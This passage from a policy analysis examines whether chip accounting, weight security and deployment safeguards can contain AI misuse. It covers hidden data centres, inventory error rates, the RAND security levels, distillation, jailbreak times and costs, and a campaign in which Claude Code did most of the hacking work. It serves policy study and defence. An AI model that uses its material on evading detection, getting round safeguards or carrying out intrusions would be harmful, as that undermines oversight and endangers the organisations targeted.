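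The OpenAI tests are consistent with this, though the results were somewhat disappointing in both biology and hacking. When Wallace and colleagues had many copies of the model answer each biology question and took the most common answer, scores did not improve. In hacking, they estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional set. An attacker with a private copy of the target software could fail that many times undetected, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live system would probably expose the intruder.

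### From one target to many

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that the computing spent on inference is sometimes comparable to a small training run. Agents contribute to this, since they may read and write millions of tokens while they plan, use tools and recover from mistakes. The number of chips in a campaign then depends on the number of targets, the tokens spent on each and the time available:

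chips = targets × tokens per target ÷ (tokens per second per chip × seconds)

*From Hype to ROI* uses a deliberately cautious speed of 3,000 tokens per second for a model with 8 billion parameters. Scaled to 32 billion active parameters, that is about 750 tokens per second on each H100. The table assumes an agent uses 10 million tokens per target, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Targets | H100s to finish in a week | H100s to finish in 90 days |
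|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 220 | 17 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 1,700 |

In the top row, memory sets the minimum number of chips, and they would be idle most of the time. In the bottom row, a fast campaign needs more chips than a large frontier cluster had a few years ago. A slower campaign needs about a thirteenth as many, but defenders who discover the first intrusions can warn everyone else before it finishes. These results depend on the assumption about tokens. If an agent needed a tenth as many tokens, the campaigns in the two lower rows would need a tenth as many chips, until memory became the limit again.

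Fraud and propaganda need far less computing per target. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) broke historical cases of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice cloning and faked images into steps and measured the computing an AI model would need for them. Even the highest estimate for each campaign was below the capacity of ten V100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2017 and which together are about as fast as one H100. The cases included a network of automated accounts that posted 50,000 to 100,000 messages around the Brexit referendum. Puri considered only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and accepts that nobody has fully proved they are good enough for the job, so the hardware estimate is firmer than the claim that such a campaign would succeed.

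Puri also measured some ordinary uses, including protein prediction, call transcription and spam detection. Each needed more computing than any of the harmful campaigns, so a chip limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop a good deal of normal business and research.

Scale matters more for other harms. Puri names drone swarms and mass surveillance as cases where more computing directly makes the harm worse. Both are mostly projects for states. Surveillance of a whole population resembles the bottom row of the table, except that the work never ends, so the operator cannot use fewer chips by taking longer.

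A small group attempting biological misuse, by contrast, needs few chips, because a single server can supply advice on its one project for weeks or months. It is uncertain whether the model's advice is good enough and whether the group can do the laboratory work, and a chip inventory doesn't help answer either question.

Many small attackers can also add up to a large problem. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) measures the growth in attacks by multiplying the number of attempts per attacker by the number of attackers. Its models generally predict more attacks when AI is available, though they predict fewer for one kind of elite espionage. Chips limit only the number of attempts per attacker. A thousand groups with one eight-H100 server each would hold 8,000 H100s in total, but no single holding would look unusual.

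A tolerance meant to prevent the small-scale cases would have to be between one chip and about 20, depending on the model. Even that would not cover gaming hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that verifying the use of tens of AI chips would also require verifying that nobody was secretly assembling 100 high-end gaming processors.

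## Whether accounting could detect so few chips

Whether inspectors could detect 20 chips or fewer depends mostly on where the chips come from. If someone takes eight registered chips out of a declared building, the register still lists their serial numbers, and inspectors can ask to see the chips. Inspectors have no such list for unregistered chips, so they would have to find the building where the chips are running.

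### Finding a hidden building

Finding hidden chips is one of the three tasks into which Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification, and its difficulty increases the most as the number of chips falls. The clearest sign of a data centre is its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but the chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Few buildings that small have such equipment, so the site looks unusual from above. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the chillers look like those on a hospital or supermarket. At 100, everything fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units, which 43 percent of American commercial buildings have.

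| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Cooling visible from outside | Others that draw similar power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw at least this much, as do smelters and paper mills |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Large hospitals, hotels and cold stores |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of American businesses |
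| 8 | 8 kilowatts | Nothing distinctive | About six American homes |

The last row extends Koopmanschap and Barten's figures to fewer chips, assuming the same power per chip. Their count of large data centres comes from a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim, which is probably too low.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the chances of detecting an undisguised site to fall sharply below a limit of about 10,000 H100-equivalents. That limit rests on one open-source classifier, a program by Joshua Clymer that picks out data centres. In its test sample, the program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Since the sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the program's real limit could lie anywhere from about 3,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents. Four sites are also very few to judge by. Still, the cooling evidence also suggests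 that smaller sites are harder to detect, and that a site with 100 chips is unlikely to be found from above.

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. An operator who expects a search can suppress some of the signs. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal and stress that the range is very uncertain. This matters for the frontier target as well as for misuse, because the significant quantity of 20,000 chips in the earlier example falls within that range. If negotiators chose that number, they could count on a search to find a careless violator, but perhaps not a determined state.

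A state could also divide its hidden chips among several buildings. Because distributed training could join such sites, Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may need to monitor even fairly small data centres. If twenty thousand chips were split among twenty sites, each site would draw only a megawatt. Every building could fall below the detection limit even if the total exceeded the significant quantity, so a search alone cannot verify a limit on the total.

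Detection is much harder for misuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) calls clusters of under eight H100-equivalents "small enough to be effectively undetectable". Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all of them, though he did not set out to study the question. He is concerned with algorithms, because about half the innovations behind two leading models needed less than eight H100-equivalents to develop. A small terrorist cell would be at least as hard to find as a small research group, because the research group may publish its results or recruit.

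### How many chips have no known owner

Inspectors would not have to rely on searching if they knew where every chip had gone, but the public figures fall far short of that. Epoch AI estimates the world's chips from company accounts, analysts' reports and press coverage. Koopmanschap and Barten use its figure of 20.2 million for the end of 2025 and call these chips, but Epoch AI's unit is the H100-equivalent. The number of physical devices is similar because many weaker chips offset the newer, stronger ones. The quarterly sales that Epoch AI lists add up to about 20.7 million devices by autumn 2025, so either number is good enough for rough arithmetic.

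Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to a particular company. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American companies own more than 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, and Google alone owns about a quarter. Of the remaining 4.5 million chips, about 1.1 million went to Chinese buyers and 3.4 million to other buyers, which Epoch AI says include smaller cloud companies, projects backed by governments outside the United States, and national laboratories. Most of these chips are untraced only because outsiders have not seen the sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that closer investigation would leave about a million unaccounted for, and they treat that as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster.

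Under a treaty, inspectors would need to know which buildings and countries the chips are in, as well as who owns them. Epoch AI has looked only for the largest buildings, and those it has identified house only about 15 percent of the stock. Its ownership data do not show which country the chips are in.

The figures are also a year old. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), released in September, still describes December 2025. The stock of chips tripled during 2025, and in May Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) forecast that it would grow two- to threefold in 2026. If it did, there are now 40 to 60 million H100-equivalents to account for.

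Smuggling is the best evidence of how many chips could disappear from the accounts unnoticed. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, or about 466,000 physical chips, were smuggled into China through 2025. That is roughly 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's. The estimate combines two methods. One starts from the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors or journalists say went missing or were diverted, and scales up to include undiscovered cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by how much each probably sells. The results are reasonably close, at 530,000 and 700,000. The biggest unknown is the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch AI assumes 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

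Much of the trade in restricted chips is in lots far smaller than a data centre would hold. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for these chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers who gave figures averaged a few hundred to about 1,200 chips each. CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable, but reporters who interviewed sellers in 2024 also heard of orders for 200 or 300 chips.

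One case looks much like a chip account that failed to balance. According to press reports that Epoch AI quotes, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia catalogued servers equivalent to about 86,000 at the company's sites. The difference does not prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the 50,000 reached China. But comparing imports with a count on site exposed the gap. A gap of 50,000 chips would matter for frontier training, but a gap of eight would have attracted no attention.

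Suppose an agreement did far better than today's export controls and produced an inventory that was 99.9 percent complete. With 20.2 million chips in the world, it would still miss 20,200, enough for 2,525 eight-chip servers. With 60 million chips, it would miss 60,000. To miss fewer than eight of the 20.2 million, the inventory would have to be more than 99.99996 percent complete.

### How large a loss stands out

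An incomplete inventory is less of a problem if inspectors know exactly what it leaves out, because uncertainty about the total is what hides a loss. If they were certain that 20,200 old chips had no paperwork, they could allow for them and still notice a new loss.

Statisticians measure that uncertainty by the standard error, written σ, which is the typical gap between the recorded total and the true one when nobody has taken anything. Inspectors have to choose how big a shortfall sets off an alarm. If mistakes follow the usual bell curve, an alarm level of 1.645σ produces a false alarm 5 percent of the time. A real loss shifts the whole curve upwards by its own size. For the alarm to go off 95 percent of the time, the loss has to put the middle of the curve another 1.645σ above the alarm level:

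detectable loss = 1.645σ + 1.645σ ≈ 3.3σ

Nuclear inspectors face the same choice. In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, Cochran (2005) writes that the IAEA's advisers proposed numerical goals in 1977 for the probabilities of detection and false alarm, alongside the significant quantity and the time allowed for detection.

If the standard error for chips were 20,000, about 0.1 percent of the world's stock, the alarm level would be about 33,000 chips, and inspectors could expect to catch a loss only if it reached about 66,000. The standard error here is an assumption for illustration, and an ambitious one by today's standards.

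| Chips actually missing | Chance that the alarm goes off |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 8 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 13% |
| 20,000 | 26% |
| 33,000 | 50% |
| 66,000 | 95% |

Losing eight chips barely changes the odds of an alarm. Inspectors could lower the alarm threshold until it caught 95 percent of eight-chip losses, but the alarm would then also go off about 95 percent of the time when nothing was missing. To detect such a loss reliably without frequent false alarms, they would need a standard error of two or three chips worldwide.

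By the same arithmetic, an agreement would need accurate accounting even with a high, frontier-based tolerance. If the significant quantity is 20,000 chips, the alarm would miss a loss of that size about three times in four. Inspectors would have to reduce the standard error to about 6,000 chips, or 0.03 percent of the stock, to catch it 95 percent of the time.

Inspectors can detect smaller losses by keeping a separate account for each site. With the same 0.1 percent error, the account for a state with 250,000 chips would have a standard error of 250 chips, and a loss of about 820 would stand out. The account for a single site with 10,000 chips would have a standard error of 10, and a loss of 33 would stand out. Site accounts could therefore reveal the loss of a few servers. They would be less likely to detect someone taking a handful of chips from each of many sites, and they would not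 cover chips that were missing from every account.

### Why chips are easier to count than plutonium

The formula suits plutonium better than chips, because a plant can only estimate how much plutonium is in its tanks and pipes. At plants that extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, Cochran puts the discrepancy at 0.5 to 1 percent of the plutonium that passes through. A small plant that handles 80 tonnes of fuel a year, about 1 percent of it plutonium, would process 800 kilograms of plutonium with an uncertainty of 4 to 8 kilograms, or up to one significant quantity. At a commercial plant ten times as large, Cochran thinks a state could divert that much in about a month without detection. More inspections would not solve this, because the error comes from the instruments.

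Errors in a chip account come from the records, and Epoch AI's figures give some idea of how they arise. Epoch AI estimated them from public information, so an inspectorate with factory records and access to buildings should be far more accurate, but it would face some of the same problems.

Delays between sale and installation make chips harder to account for. Makers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million were running, depending on how long installation takes. The other 4 to 8 million would have been in transit, in assembly plants or in unfinished data centres. If a seller removes a shipment from its books in December and the buyer adds it in February, those chips are missing from both in January. Matching the seller's and buyer's records for every shipment would fix this, but until someone does, a theft could be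 mistaken for a late delivery.

Clerical mistakes can be as large. In April 2026 Epoch AI discovered that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, because it had not subtracted them from the stock of unnamed owners. The mistake had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent. Totals also depend on which chips are counted. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not deduct retired chips, and it leaves out some smaller manufacturers. A state's declared total would be meaningless without rules for counting broken, stored and unsold chips.

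Inspectors can clear up errors of this kind by working through them, which isn't true of plutonium stuck in a pipe. The 3.3 rule therefore applies to the first total inspectors receive, before they match serial numbers. After matching, they have a list of the specific chips that nobody can show them. If eight registered chips have left a declared building, a full count will identify them.

To have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of eight absent chips in a stock of 250,000, inspectors would have to check a random quarter of the stock, or about 62,500 chips. They could automate the checks, spread them over several years, or make them only where they had reason for suspicion. The claim that accounting cannot find a few chips is therefore right for chips that were never registered, but too strong for registered chips in declared buildings, where detection depends on how much inspectors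 can spend.

### Chips made after the agreement begins

The best objection to writing off small numbers rests on this difference. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that would follow every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a controlled building. They call this kind of tracking "threshold-agnostic" because lowering the agreement's threshold from 10,000 chips to eight would not make any chip harder to follow. In the worst case, governments could halt production, since so few factories make the chips.

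Monitoring inside declared buildings has the same advantage, because inspectors or devices check each chip individually. Eight chips in a monitored hall are no less visible than the thousands around them. Koopmanschap and Barten attach two conditions. The system must cover only AI chips, not gaming or general-purpose processors, and inspectors need some external way to check chips that lack built-in security features. It is still unclear whether external devices can cover every such case.

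New chips could help report their own locations. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that reply to signals from servers in known places, so that the delay shows roughly how far each chip is from the server. Each chip would need a secret key that nobody could extract, which they expect will require better chip security than exists today.

Small thefts would still be possible. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that chips are easier to divert in transit when fewer are needed, and eight chips fit in a single server. But a theft from a tracked shipment leaves a record that chips are missing, while an old, unregistered server leaves none. Secret factories would become a concern if much simpler chips were enough, although they would still be easier to find than the small sites using their chips.

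The chips that accounting could miss are therefore mainly those made before the start date, and their share of the total may shrink quickly. Epoch AI finds that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that growth continued, these older chips would account for 30 percent of capacity after one year, 9 percent after two and 3 percent after three.

The old chips' falling share of the world's computing capacity is real progress for frontier training, at least while the leading models keep needing more chips. It helps much less with misuse, because the share falls as new chips arrive, while the old ones keep working for several years. A cap on production, like the one in the draft agreement by Scher and his colleagues, would also slow the fall. Eight old chips are equally useful to an attacker whatever their share of the world's capacity, and they will become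 more useful before they wear out, as models that run on modest hardware improve.

An attacker may also not need missing chips. Someone who rents a server from a cloud company uses hardware that is registered, tracked and where the owner says it is, so the account still balances. Catching that customer requires checking who is renting and what they run, and a lower tolerance for missing chips does not help with that.

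The most detailed work on checking how chips are used, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* by Baker and four colleagues, covers only uses of thousands of chips for several months, so that verification need not intrude on smaller activities. For uses of that size, they think states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Much of the technology for the first three does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested.

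Some of these layers could in principle detect smaller projects. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies can report a small project as well as a large one if somebody who knows about it talks or leaves a trace. But Baker and colleagues note that the success of whistleblowing depends on the number of accomplices and their loyalty. A cell with one server may involve only three people, all of them committed, whereas a secret national project may involve hundreds.

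### Whether aiming lower is worth the cost

The third premise is that a target below what inspectors can find adds burden without assurance. Suppose inspectors screened a million businesses that use about as much power as a 100-chip site, with a test that wrongly flagged only 1 percent. They would have 10,000 innocent buildings to visit, and would still miss anyone with a single server, because one server uses too little power to qualify for screening.

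Safeguards are also supposed to give warning before the harm is done, which is difficult when the harm can be done quickly. Cochran points out that the IAEA thinks a prepared state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days, yet aims to detect a diversion within a month, which leaves no time to prevent it. The problem is worse for chip misuse. Under the draft treaty, states would update their registers every 90 days, but the fine-tuning job worked out earlier would take one H100 about 13 hours. Even a perfect quarterly balance would usually reveal the loss after the work was finished. A covert training run that lasts several months, by contrast, gives inspectors at least one chance to notice in time.

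However, inspectors do not have to catch everyone. The formal purpose of nuclear safeguards, as Cochran quotes it, includes deterrence "by the risk of early detection". Epoch AI observes that detecting smuggling is easier than stopping it, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. If each shipment had an independent 25 percent chance of being discovered, a smuggler who made ten would face a 94 percent chance of being exposed at least once, compared with 25 percent for a buyer who needed one server, once. Partial detection therefore works best against suppliers, and driving them out of business can make chips harder for small buyers to get. It does less to deter a person who is planning a single attack and expects to die or go to prison for it.

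The law may deter people whom inspectors would never find. Scher guesses that making frontier AI research illegal would cut the effort going into it to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, chiefly because companies and researchers usually obey laws and investors avoid legal risk. He calls the figure speculative, and it concerns people with careers to lose, so it is little guide to how terrorists would respond. He also suggests rewarding whistleblowers, as an American programme for reporting financial crime does. That programme has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

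Records can also help after an attack. If police seize a server, they could use its serial numbers to find the last registered owner, and from there whoever sold it on. This works as well for eight chips as for 8,000, and costs little extra once factories are recording every chip. It fails if the attackers rented their hardware or used old, unregistered chips, or if the police never seize the chips.

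The third premise therefore holds for searches and for alarms on the overall balance, where trying to detect smaller losses mostly produces false leads. It is wrong about serial numbers, sales records and rewards for informants, which are cheap enough to justify even if they stop only a few attackers. An agreement could require records of every new chip and inquiries about even a single missing server, while still designing its inspections to detect losses of thousands of chips.

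## Whether weight security and deployment safeguards can carry the misuse risk

A group with eight chips still needs a capable model to run on them. Developers keep their strongest models on their own servers and sell access to them, so the group can steal the weights, use the service as a customer, or settle for a model whose weights are public. Developers use weight security against theft and deployment safeguards against misuse by customers. The fourth premise of the argument for a frontier-based tolerance is that these controls, along with defences in fields such as biology, can manage the misuse risk that a chip inventory cannot.

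### Protecting weights from theft

The usual standard for weight security comes from the American research organisation RAND (2024). Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff or breaking in with weapons. They defined five security levels, each by the kinds of attackers it would probably stop.

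| Level | Attackers it would probably stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights stored only on servers, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard |
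| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except when serving users |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND stresses that strong security in one area does not make up for a gap in another, because a thief needs only one way in.

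Limits on outgoing data can work because model weights are large. If the hardware let out only 1 megabyte per second, copying the 1,400 GB of Kimi K3.1 Pro would take 16 days, and the security team would have that long to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought this measure extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate users. The know-how behind a model is much harder to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation can be enough to pass some of it on.

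Companies do not generally publish the security level they have reached. The clearest outside estimate comes from *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk by the co-leader of a task force that wants American laboratories to have the option of SL5 within three years. She thought most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4 and some were much further behind. In the same month, Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls, including limits on outgoing data, in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic aimed these controls at sophisticated non-state attackers, which corresponds roughly to SL3.

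SL5 remains a goal, and RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it. Researchers published a first revision of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in 2026. In an essay for IFP, a Washington think tank, the RAND researchers have proposed a national effort to reach SL5. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about what would stop a determined state. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable attackers.

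SL3 matters most for misuse by small groups because it covers terrorists, criminals and insiders. A laboratory at SL2 has no particular protection against its own employees, whom RAND counts among the laboratory's biggest risks. A single leak can also undo years of protection. RAND points to leaks from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024 as at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly.

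A thief would now get much more dangerous models than those. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) recently tested OpenAI's newest models on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models broke into the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, which someone who stole the weights could also do.

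A state that stole a model's weights could also run the model on missing chips. The 3,000 missing chips in the earlier example are too few to train a new frontier model quickly, but they could run 375 copies of a stolen model the size of the illustrative one, at eight chips per copy. An agreement that tolerates thousands of missing chips therefore depends more on weight security than one that tolerates only a few.

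### Copying a model through its answers

Even perfect weight security would not stop distillation, in which a developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains a weaker one on the answers. The developer can do this through the service the strong model's owner sells, without access to the weights. RAND lists distillation separately from file theft, and most of its experts agreed that nobody knew how feasible this and other AI-specific attacks were.

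A small distillation job can be cheap. RAND estimated that running a frontier model in 2024 cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so producing 100 million tokens of answers would cost less than $500, before the provider's profit. Training the illustrative model on that much text would cost about $110 more. Copying a strong model's general ability would probably take far more data, and the developer would still need a capable model to start from.

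On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, 2026). Distillation is a common technique and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), cites a US official who said that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

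Claims about particular models are hard to check from outside. The security firm Graphistry suggested in June that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, may be a distillation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that Z.ai did not respond to questions about this.

Distillation matters for misuse because the weaker copy may not inherit the stronger original's safeguards. If the original refuses to explain how to make a pathogen, the copy cannot learn that from its answers. But the copy still learns general programming and planning skills, which an attacker can use for hacking. The original's provider also has no control over who uses the copy.

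A provider can slow distillation by limiting how many answers each customer gets and looking for accounts that ask questions in bulk. An inventory of chips would not help, because the strong model runs on its owner's declared chips and the developer of the copy may well train it on declared chips too.

### Misuse on declared chips

A chip inventory also cannot detect ordinary misuse of a commercial service. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a large case. Attackers who the company believes were sponsored by the Chinese state used its programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in at a few decision points. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September, investigated it for about ten days, closed the accounts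 and notified affected organisations. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy that works on cyber defence, describes the case as a shift from AI that assists hackers to AI that acts as the operator.

The attackers did not need any missing chips, and they probably used little computing. Assuming 10 million tokens per target, as before, one H100 running at the speed estimated for the illustrative model could handle 30 targets in less than five days. A lower tolerance for missing chips would have made no difference, but Anthropic could see the requests and the accounts that sent them.

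Deployment safeguards are the measures a provider can take with that information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, sorts them by function in a brief on biological misuse. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. They also run classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers for dangerous content, and watch how accounts behave over time. Some block users in certain countries or release a new model to a small group first. The Forum describes checks on customers' real identities as still experimental.

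Each of these safeguards has a known weakness. Refusals change what a model will say but leave its underlying knowledge intact. A classifier may miss a harmful project split across many innocent-looking requests. Criminals can pass identity checks with stolen identities, and the checks shut out people who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

Classifiers also flag harmless requests, and when dangerous requests are rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct ones. Suppose a provider receives a billion requests a day, of which 1,000 are dangerous. A classifier that catches 99 percent of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest would raise 990 correct alarms and about a million false ones. No staff could review them all, and blocking every flagged request would obstruct a lot of legitimate work.

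Account histories make this easier, but they can mislead because false alarms do not occur at random. If they did, fewer than one in 5,000 innocent accounts would have three or more in 100 requests, so an account with several alarms would deserve a closer look. But a virologist developing a vaccine might set them off all day. The provider has to know who such users are, which is the argument for vetting. Anthropic, for instance, offers trusted organisations a version of its Fable 5 model without the safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*.

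Ansari rated twenty ways of governing how people run models and found that fifteen have a technical basis in production today. But they work only if the provider cooperates and the user has low or moderate skill. Ansari rated none of the twenty as adequate against a capable state that runs its own service. Such a state controls the filters and the logs, so other governments would have to take its word for what its models do.

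Monitoring also intrudes on users' privacy, which counting chips does not. Ansari notes that checking individual requests is much more intrusive than checking large training runs. Customers who train large models are few and easy to identify, while requests to a deployed model arrive in enormous numbers and often come from other programs.

### How long safeguards hold

A jailbreak is any technique that gets round a model's safeguards and makes it produce what its developer meant it to withhold. AISI has tested more than 30 frontier systems since 2023. Its staff work with the leading companies and pose as attackers, looking for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests to the same model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says they found one for every system whose safeguards they tested. With these jailbreaks, the models gave answers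 nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

The effort required to get past safeguards has nevertheless risen sharply for the best-defended systems. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert got past the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second model took more than seven hours and required a new attack. AISI expects a novice would need far longer. However, the test measures only whether a model answers, not whether the answer is correct or whether a novice could follow it.

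Biology is one of the best-defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), by AISI's head of red-teaming, gives jailbreak times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. More capable models are not reliably safer. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for less than 10 percent of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mainly on how much work the developer puts into them.

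Protection against hacking requests seems to have improved since then. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of the newest version of ChatGPT. If the tests are comparable, that is close to what the best biological safeguards achieved about a year earlier.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the American research non-profit FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. FAR.AI's researchers built a program that combines elements of known jailbreaks into new ones, and used it to run several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models. The estimate assumes that the attacker has the same program.

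| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for every field tested, $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |

These prices are for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expertise increased the number of successful jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI also held back some of its attacks, and says that a good result does not certify a model as secure. Its failure to break two of the models is therefore consistent with AISI's record of breaking every system, since AISI's experts adapt their methods to each model.

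Even $14,000 is a modest obstacle for an organised group. It would rent an eight-H100 server for about nine days at the $8 per GPU-hour assumed earlier. But the price doesn't include the risk of exposure. Hours of failed attempts leave a record on an account, and the provider can close the account or report its owner. Even a careful group may be caught before it succeeds, and a casual user will probably give up.

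An attacker can also shop around. What counts is the cheapest route to any model that can do the job:

attacker's cost = the lowest value of (cost of getting past the safeguards + cost of use) among all sufficiently capable models

If Grok 4.5 can do a job, it doesn't matter whether defeating the safeguards on Fable 5 would cost $14,000 or $14 million. FAR.AI argues that companies with weaker safeguards could close the gap with defences other developers already use, although the strongest safeguards it tested took more than a year of steady investment. A government could legally require such defences from the few companies that run frontier models as a service.

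Such a company can also repair or withdraw a model after a failure. The US government restricted Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after its release, because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. It lifted the restriction on 30 June, after the problem was addressed, and the model returned to users worldwide the next day.

### When anyone can download the weights

Weight security and deployment safeguards don't help once a developer publishes a model's weights. RAND leaves such models out of its security levels because protecting one copy of a public file has no value. AISI points out that users can train away a model's refusals and switch off any monitoring program that comes with it. The developer also can't fix a weakness it discovers later, because it no longer hosts the model. In Davies's comparison, open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

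The developer of an open-weight model has its last chance to act before release. OpenAI judged gpt-oss-120b safe enough to publish after Wallace and colleagues trained worst-case versions of it. A wrong judgement at that stage can't be undone, because people who want the dangerous version will keep their copies even if the developer later publishes a safer one.

How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail the closed ones. Several measurements from 2026 put the gap at around half a year:

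- AISI tested hacking skill in July. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.
- Epoch AI's Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reaches the figure in the title for a newer model, GLM-5.3.
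- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) looked at overall ability and found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025, about six months earlier.

The leading open model has changed since. Sebastian Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models on 3 December, on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The gap may be smaller than half a year on some practical tasks. Axios reports that in evaluations by the security firms Graphistry and Semgrep, GLM-5.2 performed on a par with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding software flaws.

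If the gap stays at four to seven months, anyone will be able to download a model comparable to GPT-6 Astra by about mid-2027. This estimate extrapolates from AISI's general hacking tests, and open models may do worse on its hardest simulated network than the average suggests. Defenders still should not count on having much more time. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* adds that the open models are much cheaper to run than the closed models they match.

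### Removing dangerous training data

Filtering the training data is one safeguard that can still work after a model's weights are published. The developer removes material that would teach the model a dangerous ability, which keeps that ability out of the weights.

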